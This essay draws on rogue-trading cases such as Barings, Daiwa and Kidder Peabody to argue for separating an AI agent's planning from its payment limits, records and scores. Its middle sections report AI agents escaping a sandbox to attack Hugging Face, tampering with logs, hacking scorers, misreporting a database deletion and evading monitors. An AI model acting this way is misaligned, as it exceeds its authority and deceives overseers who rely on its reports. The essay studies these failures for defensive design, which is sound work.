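# What rogue trading failures teach about separating an AI agent's planning from its execution

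## How a bank divides a trade, and what the same division means for an AI agent

A rogue trader is an employee who trades outside the authority their employer has given them, according to *Rogue trader*, an ACT Wiki reference page for company treasurers. The page adds that the practice often includes breached limits, false accounting and hidden losses. Krawiec, in *Accounting for Greed*, applies the term to market professionals who buy or sell securities, commodities or derivatives without authorisation, often for the institution's own account. Banks routinely lose money on authorised trades, and the Association of Corporate Treasurers points out that losing money does not make a trade rogue.

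In a typical rogue trading case, a trader makes a loss, hides it with a false entry, and places further trades to win the money back. Those lose too, so the next false entry has to be bigger. Hidden losses at Barings, a British merchant bank, grew from a little over £200 million at the end of 1994 to £827 million by 27 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

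An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to do things such as send messages, run code and move money. A company that lets an agent pay its bills has to decide how much of a transaction's paperwork the agent may handle if it also decides on the transaction. Banks have worked out an answer to the same question for their traders, and they have a record of how it failed.

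### The life of one trade

Suppose a trader buys €10 million from another bank and pays in dollars. At the trader's bank, the front office makes the trade, the middle office measures risk and profit, and the back office confirms, settles and books the trade. The Foreign Exchange Committee, an industry group, calls the middle and back offices together "operations" in *Management of Operational Risk in Foreign Exchange* (2004, revised 2010), which sets out best practices for operations and the front office.

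The trader decides to buy. Before the deal is final, a credit system checks it against the limit the bank has approved for the counterparty, the other party to the trade, and catches a deal that is too large, however good the price. The trader then places the order by telephone, through a broker or on an electronic platform. If the two banks later disagree about the terms, they can check the recording of the call or the platform's log.

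Next the trader books the trade by entering it in the front-office system, which feeds the credit system, the back office and eventually the general ledger, the bank's master accounts. Booking catches very little by itself, but it records the trader's claim about the trade, which the later steps test. The Committee therefore wants traders to enter deals immediately, and it wants both the front office and operations to be involved whenever someone amends or cancels an entry.

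Next, the back office confirms the trade's terms directly with the other bank. The Committee's standard is to do this within two hours of the deal, and never later than the end of the day, with the message going from the operations system to the counterparty without passing through any other department. The trade body GFMA (2025) says the purpose of confirming quickly is to ensure that the details a bank has booked match what it executed and what the other side knows. Confirmation catches a "buy" that someone typed as a "sell", or a wrong amount or date. It should also catch a trade that never happened, because no other bank will have a matching record. Comparing the bank's own books with an electronic platform's log looks similar but is a weaker check, because it doesn't show what the counterparty booked.

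Settlement is the exchange of money and assets that completes the trade. In this case, the bank pays dollars and receives euros. The back office collects and verifies the account details, and the Committee would bar traders from issuing or authorising payments. Both measures guard against money going to the wrong account, by mistake or deliberately.

While the bank holds the position, the Committee wants staff outside the trading desk, preferably risk managers, to verify its valuation every day against prices from brokers or other banks. This catches valuations that make the position look better than it is. Some banks also calculate profit twice, once from the trading system and once from the operations system, and have an independent party verify both figures.

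The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing two independently kept records and explaining every difference. A bank keeps foreign currency in a "nostro" account at another bank. The back office predicts what should have moved through that account and compares the prediction with the other bank's report. The Committee lists six ways the two can differ, including money that never arrived and unexpected payments out of the account. It calls reconciliation "a main line of defense in detecting fraudulent activity".

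Suppose the trader loses $2 million on the euros and hides the loss by booking a fictitious trade, an entry for a deal that never took place, with a $2 million gain. The entry takes a minute to type, but the supposed counterparty will not confirm it, no cash will settle it, and the nostro statement will show no payment on the due date. A distant settlement date delays the last two problems but not the missing confirmation. To keep the trade hidden, the trader needs other people's checks to keep failing for as long as the loss exists.

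### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no one party can both carry it out and hide it. For example, the Committee says that nobody should be responsible for both trading and confirmation or settlement, and that nobody should be able both to post entries to the general ledger and to reconcile it. The Reserve Bank of Australia reports a similar lesson from the official inquiry into Barings, that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system.

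Computer scientists arrived at the idea separately, in two versions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles, including separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the keys can go to different programs, people or organisations. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get through. The paper mentions bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person rule for firing nuclear weapons. Two of its other principles also matter here. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and least privilege means that each program has only the access its job requires. The paper offers all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second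 look.

The second version came from commerce. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for correct records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through set procedures that keep the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. Separation of duties assigns the parts of a transaction to different people. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods came, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment.

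The two versions protect against different things. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys control whether a single request goes ahead. Clark and Wilson spread the work over time so that the record keeps matching the world outside the computer. A bank needs both because a payment can have every approval it needs and still be recorded as something it wasn't. A credit limit acts as a second key, and a confirmation checks the record against the outside world.

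### The invoice agent

Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase can be adapted to an AI agent. A company might give an agent its supplier invoices to handle. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, decides whether the company owes the money, pays, and records the payment. Managers look at a weekly count of the invoices it has cleared. Each of the agent's steps has a counterpart in the trade.

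| Step | The invoice agent | Counterpart in the trade | Who holds the counterpart | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Concludes that an invoice for €4,200 is due | Decision to buy | Front office | None; later steps test it |
| Permission | Payment limit and list of approved suppliers | Credit limit | Credit officers | A payment too large, or to a stranger |
| Action | Bank transfer | Order, then settlement | Front office, then back office | Wrong account or amount |
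| Log | Ledger entry and record of tool calls | Booking | Front office enters, back office processes | None; it is the claim under test |
| Outside confirmation | Supplier's own statement; company's bank statement | Confirmation and reconciliation | Back office, with the other bank | An entry that matches nothing outside |
| Score | Number of invoices cleared | Valuation and daily profit | Middle office | A result that looks better than it is |

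The analogy is inexact in one respect, because an agent with a payment tool can commit the company and send the money in a single call. At a bank, a trader's order and its settlement are separate events, often days apart, and different departments handle them. That delay gives the back office time to object, and an agent has no such delay unless someone builds one.

The *planner* is the part of an agent system, usually a language model, that decides what to do. It belongs in the first row of the table. The *execution layer* is the tools, credentials, code, limits and records through which the planner's decisions take effect. A *gate* is a separately controlled program that permits or refuses a proposed action, so it belongs in the permission row. A *checker* is a person, program or model that later reviews an action or record it did not produce.

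Recent designs for agents divide the work in much the same way. In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), the agent fills in a structured proposal instead of calling a payment tool directly. The proposal names whom the agent acts for and under what mandate, and a separate authority makes the decision and records which rules the proposal passed or failed. *Proof of Execution* (2026) calls for planning, authorising, making changes and recording to be kept separate. Without that separation, "the planner silently becomes the executor and the trace self-attests", meaning that the agent vouches for its own log. It also requires every action that has an effect to go through exactly one authoritative evaluation, which is the principle of complete mediation.

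"Executor" can also mean an agent rather than the execution layer. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of how agents work together, splits a task among a planner that cannot run commands, an executor that can run them but sees only a brief summary of the task, and a verifier that can read the work but not change it. Unlike the invoice agent's bank transfer tool, this executor can use its own judgement.

*Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, an opinion column by local-government IT analyst Ben Palacio, argues that someone other than the system doing the work should choose its goals, approve its actions and check the results. This is a sound list of jobs to separate, but it leaves open how anyone would know whether they are separate.

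### Formal control and practical influence

Formal control, where one party officially holds two functions that should be separate, is the easy case because an organisation chart or a list of permissions is enough to find it. If the invoice agent's credentials let it raise its own payment limit, it has formal control of both plan and permission.

Even formal control can take several steps to trace. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current access is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change who has access, or change who may make that change, and so on up the chain. An agent that cannot edit its payment limit has the same kind of indirect control if it can edit the script that loads the limit.

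Practical influence is harder to see because the permissions are all in order. Someone else holds the function, but the first party shapes what that person sees, when they see it, or how willing they are to object. To guard against this, the Committee recommends that operations staff have a reporting line independent of the business they check, and that the process for setting their pay be separate from the one for traders. A clerk whose bonus depends on the trading desk may hesitate to challenge its trades, even though the clerk is formally responsible for confirming them.

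Suppose the company using the invoice agent has a clerk telephone every new supplier before the first payment. The agent has no part in the call and no access to the clerk's records. But the clerk dials the number in the supplier file, which the agent copied from the invoice. If the invoice is forged, the clerk calls the forger, who confirms it. Neither the agent nor the clerk has broken a rule, and a review of access rights would find nothing wrong.

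For each row of the table, a reviewer has to ask who is allowed to perform the step and where that party gets its information. The second question matters more often than one might expect. Only two of the six banks below, Barings and Daiwa, formally put one trader in charge of both trading and the checks on it. At the other four, someone else was responsible for the checks.

| Bank | Discovered | Duration | Loss | Function that the trader controlled or influenced |
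|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | 1995 | 2½ years | £927 million | Booking and settlement |
| Daiwa | 1995 | 11 years | $1.1 billion | Custody of securities and its records |
| Allfirst | 2002 | About 5 years | $691 million | Confirmation and valuation |
| Société Générale | 2008 | Over 2 years | €4.9 billion | Booking, and checks on changed entries |
| UBS | 2011 | Nearly 3 years | $2.3 billion | Booking, and checks on postponed entries |
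| Macquarie | 2022 | About 20 months | $58 million | Booking, and checks on false entries |

The Barings figure includes the cost of closing the positions after the collapse. Supervisors classify such losses as operational risk, the risk of loss from failed procedures, people or systems, or from outside events. The New York Fed cites Allfirst as one example.

### McCallum's "Rogue Operator Threat"

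The comparison between rogue traders and AI agents comes from a 2026 article by Q McCallum that O'Reilly republished. (*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) had earlier compared AI systems with human insiders in general, drawing on personnel security.) McCallum argues that companies in a hurry will give agents broad reach and too little oversight, and that some agents will then do damage over a long period before anyone notices. McCallum calls this the Rogue Operator Threat. Agents will work in nearly every kind of business, not just the investment banks where rogue traders work, so there may be more of these failures and more money at risk.

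The article's main example is an agent that records sales orders that do not exist. The false records remain until someone checks them during an investor's due diligence or a budget review. McCallum's remedies come largely from the trading floor: narrow authority, human approval above some rate of activity (say, more than ten orders an hour), and people who cross-check everything the agent does. Banks also make traders take holidays, because a fraud that needs daily upkeep may surface while the trader is away. McCallum's equivalent is to wipe the agent's memory periodically or swap in a new bot.

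The sales-order example carries over better than the holiday rule. False records pile up whether they come from a motive or a malfunction, and the cure in either case is to compare them with something outside the agent's reach. The holiday rule works in a bank because a different person takes over the desk, but a new bot that runs the same model may repeat whatever the old one did.

McCallum argues by analogy and offers no test data, and the sales-order agent is hypothetical. The article also describes real incidents in which bots deleted emails and wiped a production database. These were discovered immediately, so they are evidence that agents can do harm, but not that they hide it.

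## What agents have done with access to their own limits, records and scores

The real incidents McCallum describes show agents doing harm but not hiding it. Stronger evidence comes from tests and investigations in 2025 and 2026, which found that agents had bypassed limits on their access, altered records of their own work, and interfered with the programs that scored them.

The evidence is best for scores, because testers can run the same task many times and count how often a behavior occurs. The evidence on limits and records comes mostly from single incidents, which show that something can happen but not how often. Many of the tests used very hard or impossible tasks, so their rates don't predict how often an agent that processes routine invoices would behave the same way.

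### Limits

The clearest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

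An agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems noted in its written reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. It had waited for someone else's approval, as a sound division of work requires, but the approver was another agent with no authority to give it. Some agents that read the same board refused to take part.

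These agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI later built a test and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs inside the production version of ChatGPT, with its standing instructions. A company that buys a finished product therefore probably faces a much lower risk of such break-ins than the July test suggests. But much of the good behaviour depends on the software around the model, which a buyer may replace with its own. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

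*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a separate incident the day before it announced its part in the attack. The company had paused a pre-release model that had left its sandbox (the isolated computer it ran on) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Records and reports

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both went beyond its scope and did something deceptive, and in five its steps could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the others from companies' publications, so the list doesn't show how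 common such incidents are. METR also cannot rule out that much worse incidents went unreported.

METR began the list for a risk report covering February and March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents in that attack did undertake "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". By their account, the agents quickly found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, and nearly all their effort after that, including the tampering, went into convincing the automatic scorer that the answers were legitimate. The investigators could still work out what had happened because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Anyone who relies on an agent's log needs a copy that the agent cannot edit.

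Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. The models could reach the file that stored the position on the board. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. Both models are old now, and a hopeless game encourages cheating. But the only record of the game was one that a player could change, and that design flaw is still common.

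An agent can also leave the records alone but misreport them. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, and misreported the situation. The false report matters more here than the deletion, because people need an accurate account to recover. In a later test by Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

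False reports can be hard to spot even for someone who is looking for them. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at first suspected that the automatic graders had wrongly marked honest runs as cheating, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed fine. A closer look showed small but material differences between the numbers in those descriptions and the ones in its code.

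The record that investigators have found most useful is the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while it works and before it answers. Google has evidence of how that record can go bad. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the written reasoning as well as the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results:

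- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second measure tracks the true number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of the run as at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. But they suggest that a company should be wary of rewarding or penalising an agent for what its log contains, because the log may improve while the agent's conduct gets worse.

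### Scores

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered the scoring program or obtained the answer used to check their work. o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's general set of software tasks, and in over 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run.

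The gap may exist because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which METR thinks may have made the function easier to bypass and more likely to attract attention. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

The model seemed to understand what people wanted. After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions didn't help much. On one task, most runs still included a plan to cheat when METR added a line telling the model either to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of 20 attempts included such a plan.

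The behaviour persisted into 2026. METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A manager who saw only the highest one would have badly misjudged what the model could do.

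Other recent figures vary widely between models. Some come from the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarises that document. Gray Swan's figures come from 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. peralice used a task designed to tempt agents to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

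| Model | Test | How often it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with an instruction not to |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with an instruction not to |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan | 62.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | peralice's task | 57%, or 53% with the benchmark line |
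| Claude Fable 5.2 | peralice's task | 34%, or 7% with the benchmark line |

The tests differ too much to compare rows from different ones. The best models now cheat rarely on at least one broad test, and the newer Anthropic models respond better to instructions. But in the last row, Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when the prompt identified the task as a test, so a low rate in testing may not carry over to ordinary work. peralice calls this result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' research.

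Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that developers' training methods can produce this behaviour. An agent earns reward for finishing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose finishing is worth 10 points, and the agent finishes 20% of the time if it keeps to the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks one. The monitor catches a quarter of violations and deducts 20 points for each. Keeping to the rules then earns 2 points on average, while breaking one earns 9 minus an average penalty of 5, or 4, so training favours the violation. With these invented numbers, the monitor must catch more than 35% of violations before keeping to the rules earns more. Baum adds that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the catch rate.

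In 2025, METR preferred to use the monitor to find the flaw and then repair the scoring program, rather than penalise the model. This is harder, but it removes the opportunity to exploit the flaw instead of teaching the model to hide that it did so.

### Kidder Peabody's false profits

Joseph Jett joined Kidder, Peabody & Co., a US securities firm owned by General Electric, in July 1991 to trade government bonds. His first months went badly, and his bonus that year was $5,000. He then found a flaw in how the firm's computer system calculated his profits. By the end of 1992 he was reporting enormous profits, most of which existed only in that system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004).

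A dealer can ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to split a government bond into strips, which are separate claims on each interest payment and on the final repayment, or to recombine the strips into the bond. The strips together are worth essentially the same as the bond, the exchange takes about a day, and neither side profits. Kidder's system recorded the exchange as a sale of the strips and a purchase of the bond, and it let the trader date the exchange in the future. A strip's price normally rises as its payment date approaches, so the system valued the "sale" at a higher future price and booked the difference as profit at once.

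The size of the profit depended on the amount of the bond, its interest rate and how far ahead the trader dated the exchange. For example, rebuilding a $100 million bond that paid 6% interest, with the exchange dated three months ahead, would have shown a profit of roughly $1.5 million. The trader could see the profit on the screen within 14 seconds. It then shrank a little each day and reached zero on the settlement date.

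To keep the total rising, Jett had to enter more and larger exchanges before the old profits ran out. At first the system allowed exchanges dated up to five business days ahead. An upgrade in November 1992 removed that cap, and that month he entered an exchange dated 203 days ahead. The desk reported a profit of $32.5 million for 1992, which combined $40.4 million of false profits with nearly $8 million of real losses. Kidder promoted Jett and paid him a $2.1 million bonus. According to a later SEC notice, *Orlando Joseph Jett*, the false profits over the whole period came to about $264 million and the real losses to $75 million.

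Jett controlled the entries that went into Kidder's profit calculation, though not the method of calculation. Nothing outside the firm matched those entries, because the Fed did not accept instructions for future dates. By the end of July 1993, his open entries showed Kidder delivering more of one strip to the Fed than existed. Anyone who compared the profit with the Fed's records or with cash received would have found that neither supported it.

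Jett denied that this was fraud. He said it was a carefully planned trading strategy that his supervisors had condoned, and that racial discrimination had tainted the proceedings. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), an administrative law judge found that he had intended to defraud the firm and had caused false records, but held that the securities fraud provisions did not cover what he did because the exchanges were not purchases or sales of securities. On appeal in 2004, the Commission reviewed the evidence afresh, found that he had also committed securities fraud, and rejected his defences. It barred him from working with any broker or dealer and ordered him to give up $8.21 million and pay a $200,000 penalty. In 2007, a federal court entered a judgment enforcing the payments.

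### Error, score-seeking and deliberate concealment

Three different things went wrong at Kidder. The first was an error in how the system treated the exchanges. The second was score-seeking, or raising a measure without doing what the measure stands for. Jett entered more exchanges because they raised reported profit. The third was deliberate concealment. When colleagues asked about the profits, Jett attributed them to arbitrage and customer business, and the SEC found that this misled them about the real source.

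Incidents involving agents do not always fit clearly into one category of error, score-seeking or concealment. The deletion of the shared file could have been an error. o3's interference with its scoring was score-seeking rather than an error, since the model could state that users did not want it. The log tampering in the Hugging Face attack was concealment, but it was also score-seeking because its target was the scorer. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol has a clearer example of concealment. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

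Reviewers cannot always tell whether an agent's behavior counts as cheating. METR describes runs in which o3 tried to read the answers to a programming contest, although the task did not contain any. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but said it is unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

A company can separate functions without first settling the question. The invoice agent might pay a supplier twice in error because it misread a reminder as a new invoice, or it might seek a better score by marking disputed invoices as cleared because managers judge it by the number cleared. In both cases the ledger is wrong, and someone who compares it with the bank's and the supplier's own statements can find out. If the agent can also adjust what that person sees, the mistake may last for months without any intention to hide it. Confirmation at a bank likewise catches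 both honest mistakes and fictitious trades.

Deliberate concealment calls for stronger checks because the agent may adapt to whatever the company puts in place. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same because they reason in writing on difficult tasks. Google's result matters because this protection lasts only as long as that reasoning stays informative.

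According to the same report, agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, which limits how much can be inferred about agents' aims. The report covers March to June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

### Motives that do not carry over

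Jett's reasons are easy to understand, since a poor review had put his job at risk and false profits brought him a promotion and a bonus 420 times his previous one. The other familiar explanations for rogue trading are shame at a first loss and the hope of winning it back.

Nobody has established that agents have a counterpart to any of these. They receive no bonus, and METR says a model gets no reward for its score in METR's tests. METR's explanation is that cheating earned reward during training and the behaviour carried over to similar tasks. The models cheated more than people whom METR paid to get the best scores they could on the same tasks. METR knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did, although a few did simpler things such as starting the clock late.

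The Hugging Face agents behaved somewhat like traders chasing losses. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents took greater risks as they spent more effort on a task. Unlike a rogue trader's hidden loss, though, an unsolved task doesn't grow with each failed attempt. OpenAI attributes the persistence to reward hacking and to agents that rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The agents kept working for days after they had the answers because they had read that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the extra work gained them nothing.

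This affects which of a bank's remedies are worth copying. Clawing back bonuses or threatening prosecution works on a trader's motives, and we have no reason to expect an equivalent to work on agents. The nearest substitute is a written instruction not to cheat, which in tests reduced cheating in some models but barely did so in others. Removing an agent's access to the limit, the record or the score does not depend on its motives.

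### When to require separation

A company can decide with three facts about each thing the agent touches.

The first is reach, meaning whether the agent can change a limit, record or score that other people use to check it. This includes changing it indirectly, such as by supplying the entries someone else uses to calculate a profit. The second is reversibility, which depends on time as well as on what is technically possible. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the day it goes out but have no chance a month later. The third is how much harm could build up before someone independent looks. A rough estimate is the amount at stake in each action multiplied by the number of actions between independent checks.

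The rule is then to require separation whenever the agent has reach and the harm either is irreversible or could grow beyond what the company is willing to lose. Ordinary supervision is enough if the agent has no reach, or if the harm is both small and easy to undo.

Suppose the invoice agent pays 50 invoices a week, averaging €4,200 each. If somebody outside the agent's control compares the ledger with the bank statement every four weeks, as much as €840,000 could go missing between checks. If they compare them every working day, the most that could go missing is about €42,000.

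| What the agent can change | Can the company undo the harm? | Possible size | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payment limit | Often not, once the money has gone | Up to the balance of the account | Separate before the first payment |
| Suppliers' bank and telephone details | Often not | Every payment to that supplier | Separate before the first payment |
| Ledger entries | Yes, if someone notices | €840,000 with a four-weekly check | Separate the comparison with the bank, and block changes to old entries |
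| The weekly count of cleared invoices | Yes | Whatever errors the count hides | Calculate it from the bank's records |
| Its notes on how it sorted the post | Yes | A few hours' work | No separation needed |

More frequent checks can move the ledger below the company's threshold, and a small business might reasonably choose them over hiring someone else to keep the books. But they don't help with the payment limit, because an agent that can raise its own limit can empty the account between daily checks.

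## Deciding which functions no one party may hold together

An agent that makes payments should not also set the payment limit. Barings and Daiwa each let one trader hold a similar combination of functions for years. A company can use the two cases to draw up a short list of other functions that are dangerous to combine.

### Barings

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. He ran both the trading and the back office that settled and recorded it. The main account of what followed is the Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry report, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

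Barings allowed Leeson to carry out clients' orders and to do what it called switching. The same contract on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, and when the prices differed, he was supposed to buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one. Because a purchase on one exchange matched a sale on the other, a fall in the Japanese market should have cost Barings very little. Instead, he made large unmatched bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He also sold options, which Barings never allowed. According to *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that quotes the Board's report at length, he lost money almost from the first day.

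Leeson kept the unauthorised trades in account 88888, opened in July 1992. It was nominally an error account, which temporarily holds trades that a firm cannot reconcile immediately. Senior staff normally see reports on such accounts, but he asked a systems consultant to remove this one from the daily reports to London, and it stayed off them until the bank collapsed. A separate file on margin payments still included it.

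Leeson also had to make switching look profitable. He traded between 88888 and a switching account on the exchange floor at the market price, then had the settlements staff change the price in the office's books. On 26 January 1995, for example, 88888 bought 16,276 contracts from a switching account at an average price of 18,210, but the books showed 18,378. At ¥500 per point per contract, the change moved about ¥1.37 billion of profit into the switching account, which London could see, and hid an equal loss in 88888.

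Leeson also had to make account 88888 look empty whenever someone drew up the accounts. According to a barristers' summary of a later High Court case, Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, he had false entries made at the end of most months from February 1993 to bring the balance to zero, and the office reversed them the next day.

Leeson could not pay the exchange with false entries, however. A futures exchange demands margin, a cash deposit against possible losses, and demands more as losses grow. In a UK parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1995), the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that most of the money came from London. Nobody there independently checked Leeson's requests or tried to match them to known trades. Managers seem to have believed they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why clients had apparently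 borrowed more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million. Citing confidential documents, Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* that Barings sent Singapore £760 million in all, more than twice the bank's capital.

*Not Just One Man* reproduces the Board's comparison of the profits Leeson reported with his real results:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
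|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, to 27 February | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the Barings group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million because they left out that year's £185 million of losses. Closing Leeson's remaining positions after the collapse brought total losses to £927 million.

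Barings was warned in time to avoid most of its £827 million loss. In August 1994 its internal auditors described Leeson's two jobs as "an excessive concentration of powers" and said that he could override the controls. They recommended that he give up four duties: supervising the back office, signing cheques, signing off the exchange reconciliations, and signing off the bank reconciliations. Simon Jones, a regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would stop immediately. Leeson kept all four duties, and no senior manager in London checked. About three-quarters of the money was lost in 1995.

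The Board could not determine Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone, because he declined to take part in its inquiry and legal obstacles kept it from seeing some of the Singapore documents. These gaps matter less for the question of which duties to separate, because the auditors had described his two jobs before anyone knew about the losses.

### Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi handled both trading and custody, the safekeeping of securities, at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank. Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that he spent eight years on back-office paperwork before Daiwa made him a trader in 1984. The office was small, so he went on keeping the books. He also headed the custody department, which held US government bonds for the bank and its customers.

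Iguchi covered an early loss, estimated at $200,000, by selling bonds out of custody, and he covered later losses the same way. Daiwa kept the bonds in an account at Bankers Trust, another New York bank, whose monthly statements would have shown that they were missing. But the statements came to Iguchi first. *Dark secret of Mr 52* (Usborne, 1995) reports that he threw them away and forged new ones on Bankers Trust stationery. After he confessed in July 1995, Daiwa asked Bankers Trust directly and found that the account held $3.5 billion of securities, not the $4.6 billion shown on Iguchi's latest statement.

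The official documents agree on the loss but differ slightly on the dates. The Federal Reserve (1995), relying largely on Iguchi's confession, put the loss at about $1.1 billion and dated the trading from 1984 to mid-1995. *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer, 1995), US Senate testimony by the head of the federal deposit insurer, gives 1983 as the start. The later date fits better with Iguchi's promotion, and a Japanese court also dated the first illegal trades to June 1984. The usual count of 30,000 unauthorised trades, or about 50 a week for 11 years, comes from the US prosecutors. Daiwa gave the same number in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1995).

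Examiners criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993. Daiwa's managers told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated trading from custody, but according to Helfer they had not.

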